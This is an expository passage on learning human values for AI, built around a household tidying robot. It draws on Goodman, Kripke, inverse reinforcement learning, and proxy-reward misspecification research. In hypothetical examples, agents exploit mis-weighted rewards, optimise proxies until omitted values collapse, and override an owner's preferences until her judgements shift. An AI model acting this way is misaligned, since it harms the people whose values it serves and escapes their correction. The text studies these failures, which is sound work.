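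Many philosophers object that this only describes a habit. Dorst replies that we should treat sorting good inductions from bad ones and justifying the good ones as separate tasks. Goodman wanted to do the sorting, and he thought that bringing rules and accepted practice into agreement was all the justification anyone could have. But the sorting has problems too. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, asks how to count past successes, and whether an experiment he can repeat at home thousands of times a day should count for more than one at the CERN particle laboratory that took twenty years to prepare. He adds that entrenchment would favour an old theory with many patches over a new one that is simple and accurate.

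Entrenchment helps even less in the robot's case. "Carries a name" and "would be missed" are both ordinary English, so neither rule overrides the other. Under Goodman's definition, both hypotheses are therefore "nonprojectible".

Dorst's own objection is that, by Goodman's standards, facts about entrenchment are no easier to get at than facts about which classes matter in nature. Every past use of the word "green" came before $t$. To count those uses as talk about green things rather than grue things, we must already know how the word applies to stones that nobody has examined. The record of past speech therefore fits both green and grue, as does the record of past emeralds.

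Quine looked to biology instead. He credited people with an "innate flair" for natural kinds and thought all learning needs something like it. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If it found all things equally similar, it could never form a habit. Natural selection would have favoured creatures whose sense of similarity led to successful predictions. Science later replaces parts of that sense with better standards.

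The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that the categories our ancestors found useful are not always those of mature science, so innateness is a poor guarantee that a category is the right one. The evolutionary explanation is also limited because natural selection, too, has operated only before $t$. Creatures that expected grue emeralds would have done exactly as well so far as creatures that expected green ones.

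A robot doesn't inherit a sense of similarity either. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in his *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) that successful AI requires solving some philosophical problems and evading others, and he counted Quine's problem among those to evade.

Perhaps "green" fits the structure of the world better than "grue" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains that a kind is natural if it reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests. If such kinds exist, it would make sense to base predictions on them. In 1983 David Lewis developed a version of this view in which a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and others are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of those few. "Green" is then more natural than "grue" because its definition is shorter, regardless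 of which word anyone learned first.

We seem able to discover which properties are natural only by finding out which ones support good predictions. Scorzato raises this problem for quarks, which seem natural mainly because our best theories include them. He adds that someone can build an absurd theory using only natural kinds, by stating a crude law and attaching a long list of exceptions.

Lewis's standard also causes a problem in the household case. A definition of "would be missed" in terms of mass and charge would be very long, while one of "weighs less than 50 grams" would be fairly short. A robot that preferred natural properties in Lewis's sense would probably sort the owner's belongings by weight before it considered whether she would miss them.

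### Convex regions

Gärdenfors, whose theory treats similarity as closeness in a space, proposed in 1990 that natural properties form *convex* regions. A region is convex if everything between any two of its members also belongs to it. Green is convex because any shade between two greens is green. Grue isn't convex in a space whose dimensions are the wavelength of light a stone reflects and the date on which someone first examines it. A stone at 530 nanometres (green) nine years before $t$ is grue, and so is a stone at 460 nanometres (blue) one year after $t$. The straight line between them passes through 474 nanometres one year before $t$, and a stone at that point isn't grue because it is blue and someone examined it before $t$.

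In the tidying example, a convex rule that keeps two kinds of object also keeps every kind between them, meaning every kind that matches both on each question where they agree. This requirement excludes 14 of the 16 rules that fit the owner's four verdicts. Only "missed" and "named and missed" remain, and they are the two rules that disagree about the drawing.

The convexity requirement can eliminate nearly every silly rule without identifying the right one. More seriously, the result depends on which axes we choose. If we plot stones on a grue-bleen axis against time, green becomes the property with the break at $t$. Gärdenfors needs a reason, from perception or science, to prefer the colour axis. Scorzato also thinks convexity is too strict for properties such as the quark wave function, which nobody can measure and for which any choice of distance would be arbitrary.

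### Simplicity in which language?

If we choose between the last two rules by simplicity, the obvious tie-breaker, the result depends on which words we have. "Keep it if I would miss it" is shorter than "keep it if it carries a name and I would miss it". But if the owner's family uses the word "keepsake" for a named thing that they would miss, the second rule becomes "keep keepsakes", which is shorter than the first.

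The same trick works on all of science. If a theory consists of the two laws $A = 0$ and $B = 0$, we can define $\Xi = A^2 + B^2$ and write the theory as the single law $\Xi = 0$, since two squares sum to zero only when both are zero. Any number of laws can be combined this way into one law with a single symbol. Scorzato treats the trick as an extension of grue, because for every crazy theory that agrees with the data there is a language in which it looks simple.

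Computer scientists measure simplicity exactly with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the output. That amount matters little for very long outputs. But for two household rules that differ by a few words, it can easily exceed the difference in their complexity, and then the choice of language determines which rule is simpler.

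Scorzato's remedy is to restrict the language by what people can measure. A direct measurement comes with a margin of error, and he postulates that the margin always forms one convex piece. Someone who reads a thermometer once may report 20 ± 1 degrees, but never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Now take an emerald that someone first examines so close to $t$ that the clock can't settle whether it was before or after. In ordinary terms the result is a single patch, green at about midnight. In the grue language it splits into two, grue if the examination came before $t$ and bleen if it came after. So nobody measures grue directly, and a theory about grue has to include the extra step of defining it from colour and time. He then defines the complexity of a theory $M$ as

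$$C(M) = \min_{M' \equiv M} \text{length}[P(M')].$$

Here $P(M')$ is the list of assumptions in a formulation $M'$. A formulation counts as equivalent to $M$ only if it has the same logical content and allows the same measurements with the same precision. The law $\Xi = 0$ usually fails this test, because nobody has an instrument that measures $\Xi$.

One of his examples is the joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist. Its supporters must assume that people rarely lie, except for those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, who always do. They could hide the exception by calling everyone else "Ξ-people" and saying that Ξ-people rarely lie. But then they would have to use the new term throughout history and science, and every survey on any subject would need to ask whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld, which nobody has recorded.

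This answers the language problem more precisely than the appeals to natural kinds do, but part of the problem remains, because we still have to decide what counts as a direct measurement. Scorzato accepts that this boundary is largely conventional. He presents his criterion as a description of choices on which scientists broadly agree, not as a proof that simpler theories are more likely to be true, and he tests it mainly in his own case studies.

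He does not offer it as a guide to what people want, and it would probably be a poor one. A camera can read a name or see a drawer, but no instrument measures whether an item would be missed. Given the original six items, a robot that preferred rules close to what its instruments detect would choose a rule about names or drawers.

### Plus and quus

So far, only the robot has been unsure which rule the owner meant. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of the later Ludwig Wittgenstein, raises doubt about whether the owner knows either.

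Imagine someone who has never added any number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic objects that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she had always meant *quus*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* writes as ⊕:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All her past answers fit both functions. She can't settle which one she meant by saying that she meant to "go on in the same way", since either function would be a way of doing that. It doesn't help to say that adding means putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. She has also counted only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant *quount*, which gives 5 for a heap made from two others if either had 57 marbles or more.

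In the emerald problem, the gemologist knows what "green" and "grue" mean, and wants to know which prediction her evidence supports. In Kripke's problem, nobody disputes that 68 plus 57 is 125 or that 68 quus 57 is 5. The sceptic grants the speaker a perfect memory, lets her cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind, and asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant plus rather than quus. If none does, there is no fact about which one she meant, so better evidence about her past can't help.

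Kripke rejects the intuitive answer that she meant plus because she would have said 125 if asked. He objects that her dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long for her to take in. She is also disposed to make mistakes, and what she would say is not always what she ought to say. Lewis thought that natural properties could help here as well, because addition is a more natural function than quaddition. The solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein is to stop looking for a fact about the individual. Other speakers may say that she means plus if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Some proposals for AI also appeal to shared practice.

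Dorst argues that anyone who shares Goodman's motivations should see the emerald riddle as a special case of Kripke's paradox, though he leaves open whether we should share them. The difference matters to the robot even if we don't accept his argument. If the owner already has a settled view about unsigned drawings, asking her will reveal it. But suppose the robot finds an old phone with hundreds of voicemails from her late father, and she has never thought about whether such things are worth keeping. Her answer may then settle the rule for the first time, in which case the robot could not have found it by studying her earlier verdicts.

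### Who finds out about a wrong projection?

A gemologist who predicts that emeralds are grue will find out that she was wrong when an emerald dug up after $t$ is green, whatever anyone thinks emeralds ought to look like. If a robot extends a value wrongly and throws the drawing in the bin, nothing about the drawing or the bin shows that this was a mistake, so someone has to judge that the drawing should have been kept.

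This contrast is easy to overstate. An emerald that stays in the ground cannot refute anyone's prediction, and a determined believer in grue can always blame the lamp for a contrary observation. Scorzato points out that scientists often have to ask whether a device was malfunctioning on a particular day, and that such excuses can make almost any theory fit. Many mistakes about values also show up as observable facts. "She would miss it" is a prediction about the owner, and a camera could record her searching the kitchen, asking where the drawing went and bursting into tears.

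However, her tears show that she misses the drawing, which is evidence that the robot was wrong only if missing something is a reason to keep it. Suppose she has asked the robot to help her stop smoking, and it throws away her cigarettes. She may search the kitchen just as frantically. We couldn't tell from a recording of her distress that the robot was wrong about the drawing and right about the cigarettes. We would need her judgement, or someone else's, about what the distress means.

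That judgement can also change in response to what the robot does, whereas an emerald's colour doesn't depend on what a gemologist predicts. An owner whose robot has cleared away children's drawings for years may come to think of them as clutter. Her later judgements would then agree with the robot's rule partly because the robot had been following it.

Or the robot may bin the drawing before she comes home, so she can't give the one verdict that would have corrected it. Even if she approved its handling of a thousand more passports and flyers, it would still throw away the next drawing.

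## Do a person's choices determine what they value?

The robot's owner gives only a few verdicts, but she makes choices all day. The robot could watch what she picks up, puts away and throws out, and work out which reward function would make that behaviour a good plan. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward function to a policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published some of the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their algorithms assume that the person or animal being observed behaves optimally.

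A reward function can be useful where imitation isn't. If a robot's owner moves house, a robot that only copies her has nothing to copy until she has settled in, but one that has a reward function that captures what she wants can start planning at once. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

If every outcome earns zero, every policy is optimal, so a reward of zero fits anything a person might do. Any other constant works too, provided the task lasts equally long whatever she does. Multiplying every reward by five also leaves the best choices unchanged, so it does no harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) excludes the constant reward by assuming that someone with several equally good options takes each of them at least sometimes. On that assumption, an owner who never throws away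 her passport can't be indifferent to losing it.

### Potential shaping

Other changes to the reward are harder to spot. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each situation $s$ a number, its potential, with zero for situations in which the task is over. Then change the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and arriving in situation $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

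Here $\gamma$ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much. This change is called *potential shaping*.

Suppose the owner picks a drawing up off the floor, puts it on the table, and then files it in a drawer, which ends the task. The original reward is 10 for the drawer and nothing for the table. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the plan is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If the table has a potential of 5 and everything else has zero, the step to the table earns $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ and the step to the drawer earns $10 - 5 = 5$, so the plan is still worth $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$. Moving the drawing to the table and back to the floor earns $4.5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0$, as it did before.

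Along any path, the potential added on arriving at a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the starting potential remains, and it is the same for every plan that starts there, so the best plan doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that positive rescaling is the only other change to the reward that is guaranteed to preserve the best plan unless we know more about the environment.

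A person who read the second reward function would wrongly conclude that the owner likes having drawings on the table. But a robot would act the same way whichever of the two functions it used to plan.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out how much ambiguity remains when a learner has unlimited data of a given kind. They call a reward function *partially identifiable* if the data narrow it down to a group of candidates but can't single one out. The table gives some of their results.

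| Unlimited data on | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any reward that makes the same actions best |
| Choices with random errors, where worse actions are less likely | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between the chance outcomes of one action |
| Comparisons, with random errors, of whole courses of events | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
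| Comparisons, with random errors, of fragments of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Comparisons of fragments without errors | The scale of the rewards and the rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments much more |

Oddly, comparisons with errors reveal more than comparisons without them. The standard model says that a person prefers fragment 2 to fragment 1 with probability

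$$P = \frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}},$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are their total rewards and a larger $\beta$ means fewer errors. If $\beta = 1$ and the owner picks the photo over the flyer 73% of the time, the photo is worth 1 more. If she picks it 95% of the time, it is worth about 3 more. Someone who never errs picks the photo every time in both cases, which gives only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage depends heavily on errors following exactly this pattern and on seeing each comparison many times.

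Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the robot will use the reward function. The ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining candidates recommend the same policy, which is true for most of the kinds of data studied as long as the environment stays the same.

Comparisons without errors are an exception. If an owner always ranks a photo above a postcard and a postcard above a flyer, the robot may learn only that order. The order isn't enough for it to choose between saving the postcard for certain and tossing a coin to save either the photo or the flyer. Saving the postcard is better if the photo, postcard and flyer are worth 3, 2 and 0, but the coin toss is better if they are worth 3, 1 and 0.

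### When the odds change

Ambiguity that was harmless in one environment can become serious in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal chance. One reward function gives 1 to each outcome, and another gives 2 to A and 0 to B. The expected reward is the same:

$$\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(1) = \tfrac12(2) + \tfrac12(0) = 1.$$

For instance, the owner takes old books to a charity shop, which sells half of them (A) and pulps the rest (B). Keeping a book is worth 0.5 to her. Under the first reward function she wants the shelf cleared, while under the second she wants someone to read the book. She should give the book away under either function, and we can't tell the two functions apart from her choices while the odds stay even. Suppose the shop then starts pulping every book. Giving a book away is now worth 1 under the first function and 0 under the second, so a robot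 with the first function keeps taking her books to the shop, while a robot with the second leaves them on the shelf.

Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result. If the odds for an action change at all, some reward function fits all the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action any expected value we like under the new odds. Let the chance of pulping rise from 50% to 60%, and let $a$ and $b$ be the rewards for A and B. To make the action worth 100, we need

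$$0.5a + 0.5b = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4a + 0.6b = 100,$$

which gives $a = -494$ and $b = 496$.

Rewards that extreme are implausible for a used book. If we require both rewards to lie between 0 and 2, the action must be worth between 0.8 and 1.2 under the new odds, so a small change in the odds can cause only a small error. But that limit is an extra assumption, and it helps much less when the odds change completely. If every book gets pulped, the action's value can still be anything from 0 to 2.

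The ambiguity also disappears if rewards can depend only on the situation and the action, not on what happens next. Skalse and colleagues point out that this assumes the person doesn't care what happens next, but an owner who hopes someone will read her books does care. The robot could instead ask her to compare a sale with a pulping, or watch her deal with several shops that have different odds.

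In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh study a version of the second approach. An agent performs a series of tasks for a person and sees a demonstration whenever it surprises her by doing worse than she would have. The aim is to surprise her in as few tasks as possible. This works if she can tolerate a few surprises, which is easier when the tasks involve replaceable things, such as paperbacks, than when they involve the only copy of a drawing.

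### Separating values from mistakes

So far we have assumed that the robot knows how the owner's choices depend on her values: she either always chooses the best option or makes random errors of a known kind. But real people also make systematic mistakes. An owner who throws out drawings whenever she is in a hurry might not care about drawings at those times, or she might care and fail to notice them.

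Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her skill, biases and blind spots. A pair fits her policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume the learner already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer won't help.

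Even so, every reward function is consistent with her behavior, because for any $R$ there is a planner that produces that behavior from it. The five pairs of planner and reward function below all fit the owner who loses drawings when she is in a hurry.

| Pair | What she values | How she chooses | What a robot that served those values would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p, R)$ | Keeping the drawing, the passport and so on | Sensibly, but carelessly in a hurry | Take the drawing out of the bin |
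| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores her values | Anything at all |
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | Doing exactly what she does | By taking the best immediate reward | Leave the drawing in the bin |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | Doing anything except what she does | By taking the worst immediate reward | Whatever she wouldn't do |
| $(-p, -R)$ | The opposite of the first row | By working against her own values, with lapses in a hurry | Throw out the passport too |

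$R_\pi$ gives 1 for each action she would take and 0 for every other action. The planner $-p$ treats any reward function as $p$ would treat its negative, so the two minus signs in the last pair cancel.

People would laugh at every row but the first, and a natural way to exclude the others is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails. Write $K$ for Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure of simplicity. Any pair that fits can produce her policy if we run the planner on the reward function, which adds little to the program. Once we have the policy, building the pair $(p_\pi, 0)$ from it also adds little. So for every pair that fits,

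$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is a small constant. The same holds for the two pairs that use $R_\pi$. No explanation of her behaviour can therefore be much simpler than these three absurd ones. The last pair differs from the first by only two minus signs, so those two are about equally complex.

They prove these results for languages in which a few basic operations, such as running a planner or reversing a sign, need only short programs. They accept that in some contrived languages the sensible pair is the simplest.

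They also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably *more* complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it has to record exactly how large each of her biases is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to include such details. What counts as an error also varies between cultures, and even within one person. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

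The conjecture is open to doubt. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces the owner's behaviour works by running her real planner on her real reward function. The absurd pairs would then contain the sensible pair, so they would be slightly longer. If they were just ten bits longer, a learner that halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit would favour the sensible pair by about 1,000 to 1.

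The pair with the reversed signs is harder to dismiss, because the shortest program need not indicate which quantity is good. A program that maximises reward is about as long as one that minimises cost. If the shortest program for the owner's behaviour minimises a number, a robot that treats that number as her reward will get her values backwards.

### Which assumptions would help?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which it can't derive from observation alone. These are assumptions about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They treat their result as a case of Hume's point that we can't deduce what ought to be from what is. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

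The simplest assumption is that people choose well apart from random errors. This is too strong, because someone who repeats the same mistake will then appear to want its result. Researchers can also model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate them together with the person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in starting with a planner that makes only random errors and adjusting it to fit a person's systematic ones. These approaches can work because they all treat some pairs in the table as more likely than others.

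The forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes predicting what people will do from learning their preferences in order to satisfy them. The owner who values nothing and the owner who values her drawings behave identically, so both accounts would be fully accurate in a test of their predictions.

Looking inside the person might provide further evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards can beat her very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and trust her cards, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These goals are opposites in this hand, yet either explains the call. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance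 is above half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is *below* half. This would settle the matter only if we knew what each part of the procedure stood for, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

The framework also clarifies the worry about an owner who comes to see drawings as clutter after a robot has cleared them away for years. Her new behaviour fits a pair in which her values include a dislike of drawings in homes with such a robot, but it also fits one in which her values have not changed and the robot has overridden them. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an agent *overrides* someone's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own policy serves that function badly. They admit this definition is too broad, since a robot that fails to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding her.

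### Scorpions and vaccines

Suppose the robot has good assumptions and has correctly inferred everything its owner's choices reveal. It can still be wrong about the owner's other values, because people care about far more than their behaviour reveals. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the *value generalization problem*. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never found one there and run away. The problem gets worse as AI systems become able to bring about more outcomes, including new technologies and disasters that no one has faced.

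Statistics can help in some areas. Spotify, for example, can predict whether he will like a band he has never heard, because it has data on many other listeners. But many situations are too personal for such data to be reliable, and some have no precedent.

His solution relies on people valuing many things for the sake of other things. He doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because a scorpion threatens health and bodily integrity, which the cousin presumably values. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine helps, we can infer that she values being vaccinated. If we see her get a flu shot, we can also infer that she wants to avoid flu.

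An algorithm that treats every chosen outcome as rewarding in itself would miss this. It might infer that Miriam likes *being vaccinated* and recommend a vaccine that doesn't work.

de Font-Reaulx gives a formula for the value of an outcome $o$ that affects other outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

The term $r(o)$ is the intrinsic value of $o$, what it is worth for its own sake. The impact on $x$ is the difference that $o$ makes to the expected value from $x$. His definition simplifies to

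$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = [V(x) - V(\neg x)] \times [P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)],$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and the probabilities are the person's own. The first bracket measures how much $x$ matters to her, and the second how much more likely she thinks $o$ makes it.

Suppose flu is worth $-10$ to Miriam and no flu is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 30% to 10%. The vaccine's impact is $10 \times (0.9 - 0.7) = 2$. If the needle is worth $-0.5$, being vaccinated is worth 1.5. If she is already immune, the vaccine doesn't change her risk, so being vaccinated is worth $-0.5$.

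He adds that the probabilities should reflect what $o$ would cause. Otherwise the vaccine might get credit for the good health of the kind of people who choose it. The list of effects also has to avoid double counting. If avoiding flu is valuable partly because it prevents missed work, missed work shouldn't be listed separately.

On this basis, de Font-Reaulx holds that human values have a rational structure that makes them predictable, even for outcomes without precedent. He rejects the common view that they are irreducibly complex. He cites neuroscience that explains much of human motivation by calculations of expected value, and he notes that people successfully predict what strangers want every day. He is especially optimistic about predicting how people would value catastrophes, since a disaster would damage so many things they care about.

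### When the basic values are unclear

The scorpion is an easy case because health, comfort and a good night's sleep all count against it, so the prediction is the same however a person ranks them. The formula can extend values a long way when the relevant basic values all support the same judgment, as they probably do for most catastrophes.

Inferring a value from a choice is harder. Miriam may have got her flu shot to avoid flu, to protect her grandmother, or because her employer required it. A robot could find out which if the rule changed or her grandmother moved away, but it couldn't tell from the shot alone. To make such inferences, de Font-Reaulx relies on prior information about people. If Ben picks up a can of anchovies and we already know that he hates them, we can infer that he meant to pick up tuna. This is sensible, but it assumes we already know some of Ben's values, and Armstrong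 and Mindermann asked how a learner could come to know any of them.

Basic values can also conflict. Suppose the owner cares about both remembering her child's early years and having a calm, uncluttered home. The memories have weight $w$ and the calm home has weight 1. Keeping an item raises the probability of remembering by some amount and lowers the probability of a calm home by 0.2.

| Item | Gain in chance of remembering | Value of keeping it | Her choice |
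|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 0.6 | $0.6w - 0.2$ | kept, so $w > 1/3$ |
| Ticket stub | 0.1 | $0.1w - 0.2$ | thrown away, so $w < 2$ |
| Child's drawing | 0.3 | $0.3w - 0.2$ | none yet |

The robot should keep the drawing if $w$ is above $2/3$ and throw it away if $w$ is below. Her earlier choices are consistent with either case, even though the robot knows exactly what she cares about and how each item affects it. More choices could narrow the range of possible $w$, but there may always be some new item whose threshold falls inside the remaining range.

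False beliefs raise a different difficulty. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health. The formula gives smoking a positive value when it uses his own probabilities, but may give it a negative one when it uses accurate probabilities. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of the two values an AI system should serve.

The formula also takes intrinsic values as given, and some of them may not be definite enough to use. De Font-Reaulx defines how much someone values an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, which lets people have values about things they have never considered. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. The owner may want to keep her late father's voicemails for their own sake, in which case the robot can't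 derive the answer from a more basic value. If she would say "keep them" after a question about her father but "delete them" after a question about clutter, the definition gives two answers, and the formula doesn't determine which to use.

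## What goes wrong when the reward has the wrong features?

Suppose the owner knows exactly what she values and asks an engineer to write it into the robot's reward function. He can't give a number to every possible state of the house, so he picks some features and gives each a weight. The reward for a course of events $\xi$ is then the weighted sum

$$r(\xi; w) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(\xi),$$

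where $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the amount of feature $i$ in $\xi$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Researchers call this a *linear reward*.

If the features are "carries a name" and "lay in a drawer", the child's drawing and the flyer both score zero on both. They get the same reward whatever the weights are, and more verdicts from the owner wouldn't change that. The weights only set how much each feature on the engineer's list counts, so a difference he left off the list can't affect the reward.

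### Missing, irrelevant and inseparable features

A list can leave out a relevant feature, as this one leaves out "would be missed", or include an irrelevant one, such as the drawer. It can also contain two features that always vary together in training, so we can't tell from the data which of them should get the weight.

This last problem can be severe. Suppose the engineer lists "carries a name" and "would be missed" as features, and every training item has either both or neither. Items with both should score 1, and items with neither should score 0. Each of the three pairs of weights below fits these scores perfectly.

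| Weights (name, missed) | Passport: both | Flyer: neither | Junk letter: name only | Drawing: missed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, −2) | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |

Any two weights that add up to 1 would fit equally well. With (3, −2), the robot values a junk letter three times as much as a passport and would go out of its way to get rid of a drawing. Many learning methods penalise large weights, which here would lead to (0.5, 0.5). That avoids the extremes but still wrongly makes the letter and the drawing equally valuable.

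*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small weight on an irrelevant feature can determine what an agent does if the agent can collect the resulting reward repeatedly. In its example, reaching a goal gives a large reward $M$, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. A stepping stone on the way to the goal has no value in itself, but a slightly wrong reward function gives an agent that stays there an average of $M/20$ per step. If $M$ is 100 and each wait lasts 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal yields about 0.1 per step and staying on the stepping stone yields 5, so the agent stays there and never reaches the goal.

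### Leaving out something valued

An owner who tells her robot only to keep surfaces clear has left out nearly everything she cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when such an omission causes minor problems and when it causes disaster.

Their model describes the state of the world by $L$ attributes, $s_1, \dots, s_L$. The person wants more of every attribute, so her utility $U(s)$ increases with each. The attributes compete for resources, and a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases with each attribute. This constraint works like a budget. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives the robot a *proxy utility* that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and the robot raises the proxy as far as the budget allows. The model assumes nothing about how the robot does this.

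They first show that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy.

Driving an omitted attribute to its lowest value needn't be terrible if that value is tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which it is terrible. The first is that, for every level of utility, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, optimising the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given number.

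A small example shows how the loss grows. Let $s_1$ stand for clear surfaces and $s_2$ for family mementos, with $s_1 + s_2 \le 0$ and

$$U = -e^{-s_1} - e^{-s_2}.$$

Under this utility function, an increase in an attribute matters less when there is already plenty of it. At the start both attributes are 0, so $U = -2$. A robot whose reward includes only $s_1$ pushes $s_2$ as low as it will go. If the lowest value is −5, utility ends at about −148, and if it is −10, at about −22,000. In both cases, clearing the surfaces adds less than 1 to her utility.

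Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The designers' proxy includes only revenue and engagement, because those are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16. As it raises the proxy score, it could pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), which has the highest possible utility, 20. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the others are 0, which gives a utility of only 14.1. The designers would benefit at first but end up worse off than when they started.

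That loss is only about two points. Squares also grow as a number falls further below zero, so this example fits the model's assumptions only if no attribute can be negative, which limits the damage. The theorem's conclusion of unlimited loss requires an omitted attribute that can become very bad, attributes that compete for the same resources, and a robot that nobody stops.

They also examine what happens without some of these assumptions. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it is, any gain in a suitably written proxy is a real gain. But to do this it has to know what to hold constant, and the designers left those attributes out partly because they couldn't list them all. The owner could instead revise the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot may sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one, and her safest choice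 is then to switch it off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing, though, she can get reliable improvement for a short while by listing the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which measures how much utility a little more of the budget would buy. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two with about 0.07, so the designers' proxy is the right one at first. When all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and it is time to stop. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly lists this work among proposals to limit how far a system optimises a flawed objective.

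### The written reward as evidence

A robot could also take its reward function less literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward a designer writes as evidence about the reward she intended. In their example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later meets lava, which she never thought about.

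The method starts from an assumption about Alice: she tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments she has in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote, $w$ a candidate for the weights she intended, and $\tilde M$ the environment she was thinking of. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average amount of each feature that a robot collects if it follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. The probability that she would write $\tilde w$ if she intended $w$ is then

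$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a better designer. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each candidate:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

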